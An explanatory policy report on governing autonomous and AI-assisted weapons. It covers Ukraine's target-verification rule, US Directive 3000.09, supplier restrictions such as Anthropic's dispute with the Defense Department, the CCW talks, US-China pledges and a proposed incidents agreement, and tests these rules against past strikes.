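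Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Under this rule, software may steer the drone as long as a person has confirmed the target, which fits the ministry's purchases of terminal guidance better than Mako's claim that Ukraine bans AI in that stage. The same article states that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons, so the rule is probably an internal instruction and not a law.

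Nobody outside the ministry can check whether units obey the rule, because a strike looks much the same on the ground whether a person or an AI chose the target. Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 test and Fedorov's account of Crimea both suggest that Ukraine has made exceptions.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators almost always face pressure to defer to the machine. The West Point cadets give some reason to doubt this, since they followed wrong advice in only about 8 per cent of cases and rejected correct advice far more often. But the cadets did not face the pressure of having to explain to a commander why they had overruled the system.

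The number of targets is not a strong reason for hasty approval. Avengers marks about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, and ten analysts working 40 hours each could spend two minutes on every one. Air defence is different, because a drone may arrive before an officer has had two minutes to check it.

Even a careful officer sees only part of what matters for escalation. The officer can confirm that a picture shows a radar without knowing that Russia relies on it to detect nuclear missiles.

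### US Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the phrase Mako criticised as vague.

The directive relies mainly on reviews. Senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. The department must also test the weapons in realistic conditions. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get new instructions from an operator. That requirement could limit stray weapons and attacks that continue after a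 ceasefire.

The reviews have large exceptions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive them when the military need is urgent. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or mass attacks don't need the special review if they fire at objects and not at people. Patriot is one of these weapons, so the review does not cover the kind of weapon behind the best-documented cases of mistaken identity.

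The directive binds only the United States, and the department can rewrite it. Since 2023 Congress has required the department to report any changes, and to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and fields. These reports let American legislators check compliance to some extent, but a rival government has to trust what the department says.

### Limits set by suppliers

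A company that sells AI to an army can limit how the army uses it, either by contract or by building limits into the product. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its model Claude, which the department already used. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that current models were too unreliable to fire weapons without a person involved.

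In late February the department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued, and early court rulings were mixed. OpenAI reached its own deal with the department almost immediately and said the deal included similar safeguards.

The dispute shows that a contract term is weak when the customer is a government that can punish the supplier and turn to a competitor. A supplier also can't easily check what a military does with a model on a classified network.

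Technical limits are harder to get around. The speed limit on Starshield, the US satellite service, slowed Ukrainian drones whether or not Ukraine agreed with it. But a supplier can impose such a limit only through a service it keeps running. The Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia carried a small Nvidia computer that works without a connection to the company, and autopilot software such as ArduPilot is free. Suppliers can therefore restrict advisory models and communications much more easily than they can restrict cheap drones that recognise targets by themselves.

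### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

For more than a decade, diplomats have used the phrase "meaningful human control" to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Holland Michel (2026) blames the phrase for part of the diplomatic deadlock in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Some people take it to mean that a person must pull the trigger. Others think an engineer exercises control by writing the targeting software, even if the weapon later makes each decision alone.

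Holland Michel also finds the phrase too passive, because an army can satisfy it with a kill switch that nobody ever uses. The article proposes "mindful" control, in which the user pays attention and notices when they are tired, rushed or biased. The weapon's interface could make the user check other sources for nearby civilians before approving an attack. After a mistake, investigators could ask whether the user had trusted the machine blindly.

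Attention is harder to document than a kill switch, so the word "mindful" would probably cause disputes of its own in a treaty. The enforced check is more useful because a required look at another source, like the second sensor in the false-alarm example, could catch many mistakes.

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, wants to move the human decision elsewhere. Carey argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that approval of each attack needs a radio link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. Jamming and the sheer number of drones remove all three near Ukraine's front line. Under Carey's proposal:

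- Testers certify how far each weapon can be trusted with each type of target.
- A commander divides the battlefield into cells and sets the highest level of autonomy allowed in each, for a limited time. An empty stretch of enemy ground might allow full autonomy, while a cell with a hospital would require a better-certified weapon or a person's approval.
- The drone carries the map and a clock, and changes its behaviour when it crosses a boundary or the time runs out. It needs no radio link for this.

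Armies already work this way with no-fire areas and "kill boxes", zones where they allow attacks for a set period. Carey's proposal would also leave a record of who opened each cell and when.

Carey focuses mainly on responsibility for mistakes, but the same map could also help prevent escalation. A government could close a strip along a neutral border, or the cell around an early-warning radar. The time limit could also help ceasefires hold, because a drone with a 30-minute window could break a truce only in the first half hour of the truce, even if nobody could recall it.

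The map works only if the drone can determine its position accurately. Suppose a jammed drone's position error grows by 2 per cent of the distance it flies. After 400 kilometres, it could be 8 kilometres from its calculated position. To keep it out of a neighbouring country, its owner would have to forbid attacks within 8 kilometres of the border. That would put some military targets out of reach, which an army fighting for survival may not accept.

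A mistake in the map can also do more damage than mistakenly approving a single target, because it affects every drone that enters the cell. Carey would welcome maps drafted by AI as long as people make the final decision. But a tired commander could approve a whole map as carelessly as an analyst approves one target.

Some people think Ukraine should not accept any new limits while Russia is trying to conquer it. Hoskins told UNITED24 Media, "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible". Rules that led Ukraine to lose pilots or territory would also favour Russia if Russia ignored them. But Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, who study the ethics and law of war, argue in Asia Times that an enemy's conduct does not release a state from its obligations under humanitarian law, and that meeting those obligations is part of what makes its use of force legitimate.

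The survival argument is strongest as a reason not to wait for a treaty that may take years, and much weaker as a reason to ignore existing law. It also applies to some uses of drones more than others. Ukraine urgently needs drones that can finish an attack despite jamming at the front. It has less need to let software choose targets near Estonia, where a mistake could lead an ally to withdraw its support.

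### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the convention's group of experts agreed on a list of elements for a possible agreement. The list includes the group's first agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system: weapons and other technology that together can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without an operator stepping in.

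The definition leaves some cases unclear. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that earlier drafts covered only technology that was "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The new wording could also cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a program confirms it and any available weapon attacks it. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it might include equipment that only sometimes feeds such a network. The words about loss of life, however, could exclude interceptors that destroy only uncrewed drones, like the one that began the exchange in the border scenario.

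At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the group's chair said that the elements also cover human judgement and control, risk reduction, and accountability. Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had forced the removal of important paragraphs at the last minute. France listed what was missing, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

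The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August about the group's July draft, asked for stricter rules. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people and for restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can stop being military targets before a weapon reaches them. For example, a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use when a drone arrives in the afternoon.

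The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would protect civilians, but it could do little to prevent escalation and might even steer weapons towards targets that are dangerous to attack. Russia's early-warning radars and nuclear-capable bombers are military by nature, so the rule would allow an autonomous drone to attack them. The UN talks grew out of humanitarian law, which determines whether an attack is lawful and limits the harm to civilians, but a lawful attack can still bring two nuclear powers closer to war.

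The convention's review conference in Geneva decided on 21 November what to do with the elements. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing law was enough and had argued in September that each state should decide how to control its weapons.

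The conference settled on a mandate for the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

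Broad support has not changed the positions of the states whose weapons matter most. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had voted for a resolution on AI weapons on 29 October. Supporters could avoid a single-state veto by negotiating a treaty outside the convention. Russia would almost certainly stay out, so the treaty would not limit either side's drones in Ukraine unless Ukraine accepted the limits alone.

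Checking compliance with a treaty would be hard even if every country joined. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Software gives off no such signal, and changing one setting can make a drone that waits for a pilot's approval attack on its own. A soldier can change the setting back before an inspector arrives.

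Even past use is difficult to establish. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had ever used such weapons, according to Burkhalter (2026), in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*

### Promises between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addresses the danger of a system like Perimeter, or of a leader who hands the launch decision to a machine to make a threat believable. It does not cover software that raises an alarm or suggests a response, although a false alarm could in practice determine the decision.

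Neither side can verify that the other is keeping the promise. By Horowitz's reasoning about second-strike capability, the United States has little to gain from breaking it. The promise is less reassuring in a war like the one in Ukraine, because Russia has not made it.

After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Without a text, "involved" is undefined, and it could describe an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds or a commander who only switches a weapon on.

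In September 2026, after an earlier summit, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel lets a government explain a malfunction before the other side retaliates, which could help in a clash between American and Chinese uncrewed vessels. It does not prevent the first error.

A hotline's usefulness depends on how early it is used. In the border scenario, duty officers with an open line and the authority to call off weapons might have stopped the loitering munition before it hit the radar. A line between ministries would have opened after all seven soldiers were dead, though it could still have helped ministers decide that the deaths were not the start of an invasion.

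Neither Russia nor Ukraine takes part in the channel. If a drone strays into Romania or Poland, the connection that matters is between Russia and NATO.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and near misses between their ships. The two countries agreed not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at passing ships, and to announce manoeuvres with agreed signals. Their navies met every year to review complaints.

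That agreement governed behaviour that the other side's captain could see, rather than how many ships either navy had or what weapons they carried, so no inspections were needed. Rules for autonomous systems could work the same way. States might agree that uncrewed aircraft keep a set distance from each other's borders and warships, or broadcast a signal that identifies them as uncrewed. A rival could check compliance with radar and radio receivers, without seeing any code.

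Horowitz mainly envisions a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing US-China talks about incidents at sea. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and sixty countries have endorsed, is a voluntary precedent, but it does not require signatories to explain accidents.

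A duty to hand over flight records would make an agreement much more useful for attribution. Take again a government that puts the chance of a deliberate probe at 30 per cent, and assume that a state running a probe never hands over its logs. The more often innocent states do so, the more a refusal reveals:

| Share of innocent states that hand over logs | Chance of a probe if no logs arrive |
|---|---|
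| 50% | 46% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 90% | 81% |

An agreement that raised the share from 50 to 90 per cent would let a government draw a fairly firm conclusion from silence and give an innocent state a reliable way to clear itself. Both depend on the logs being genuine, which can be hard to establish, as the dispute over Putin's residence showed. A state could make its records more credible by depositing a sealed copy of each mission file with a neutral body before launch. Armies would resist this in wartime, because a leaked file would give away the target.

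Russia inherited the 1972 agreement, so it has experience with such rules. But a state that uses ambiguous incursions to test its neighbours has little reason to sign an agreement that would make those incursions easier to explain.

### Testing the rules on past incidents

Human approval did not save the crew of the British Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot's operators had no time to question its classification of the plane as a missile. Carey's map might have saved the airmen. Coalition aircraft controlled the skies and the Tornado was returning to its base, so a commander could have marked the approach to the airfield as an area where no battery could fire on its own authority. This limit would also slow the defence against a real missile on the same path.

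The rules would have prevented the Zaporizhzhia strike only if Russia had wanted to obey them. Limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would have ruled out a petrol station as a target. But Russian operators chose that station themselves, even though existing law already protects civilian objects.

The Ukrainian drone that hit the Auvere power station in Estonia is a better case for technical limits. A person had presumably approved its original target, so another approval would not have prevented the strike. A rule that disarmed the drone once it might have crossed a border could have kept the warhead from exploding, if the software had detected that the drone was off course, though it would still have come down in Estonia. Ukraine's apology to Finland for similar stray drones shows that friendly governments can handle such incidents without a formal channel.

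The drones over Poland in September 2025 are the strongest argument for an incidents agreement. Two days later, NATO's secretary general still could not say whether Russia had meant to send them. A duty to produce flight records would have given Moscow a way to prove an accident, and a refusal to produce them would have been stronger evidence of intent. NATO would probably have strengthened its air defences either way, but it would have had better evidence for deciding whether to go further.

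Neither human approval nor the UN elements would have helped prevent the 2024 attack on the Armavir radar, since people apparently chose the target and a radar is a military object. An agreement to leave early-warning systems alone would have covered it, but Ukraine and Russia have none. The United States told Kyiv that it was concerned. Attacks on those radars have been very rare since, though nobody outside the American and Ukrainian governments can tell whether the complaint is the reason.
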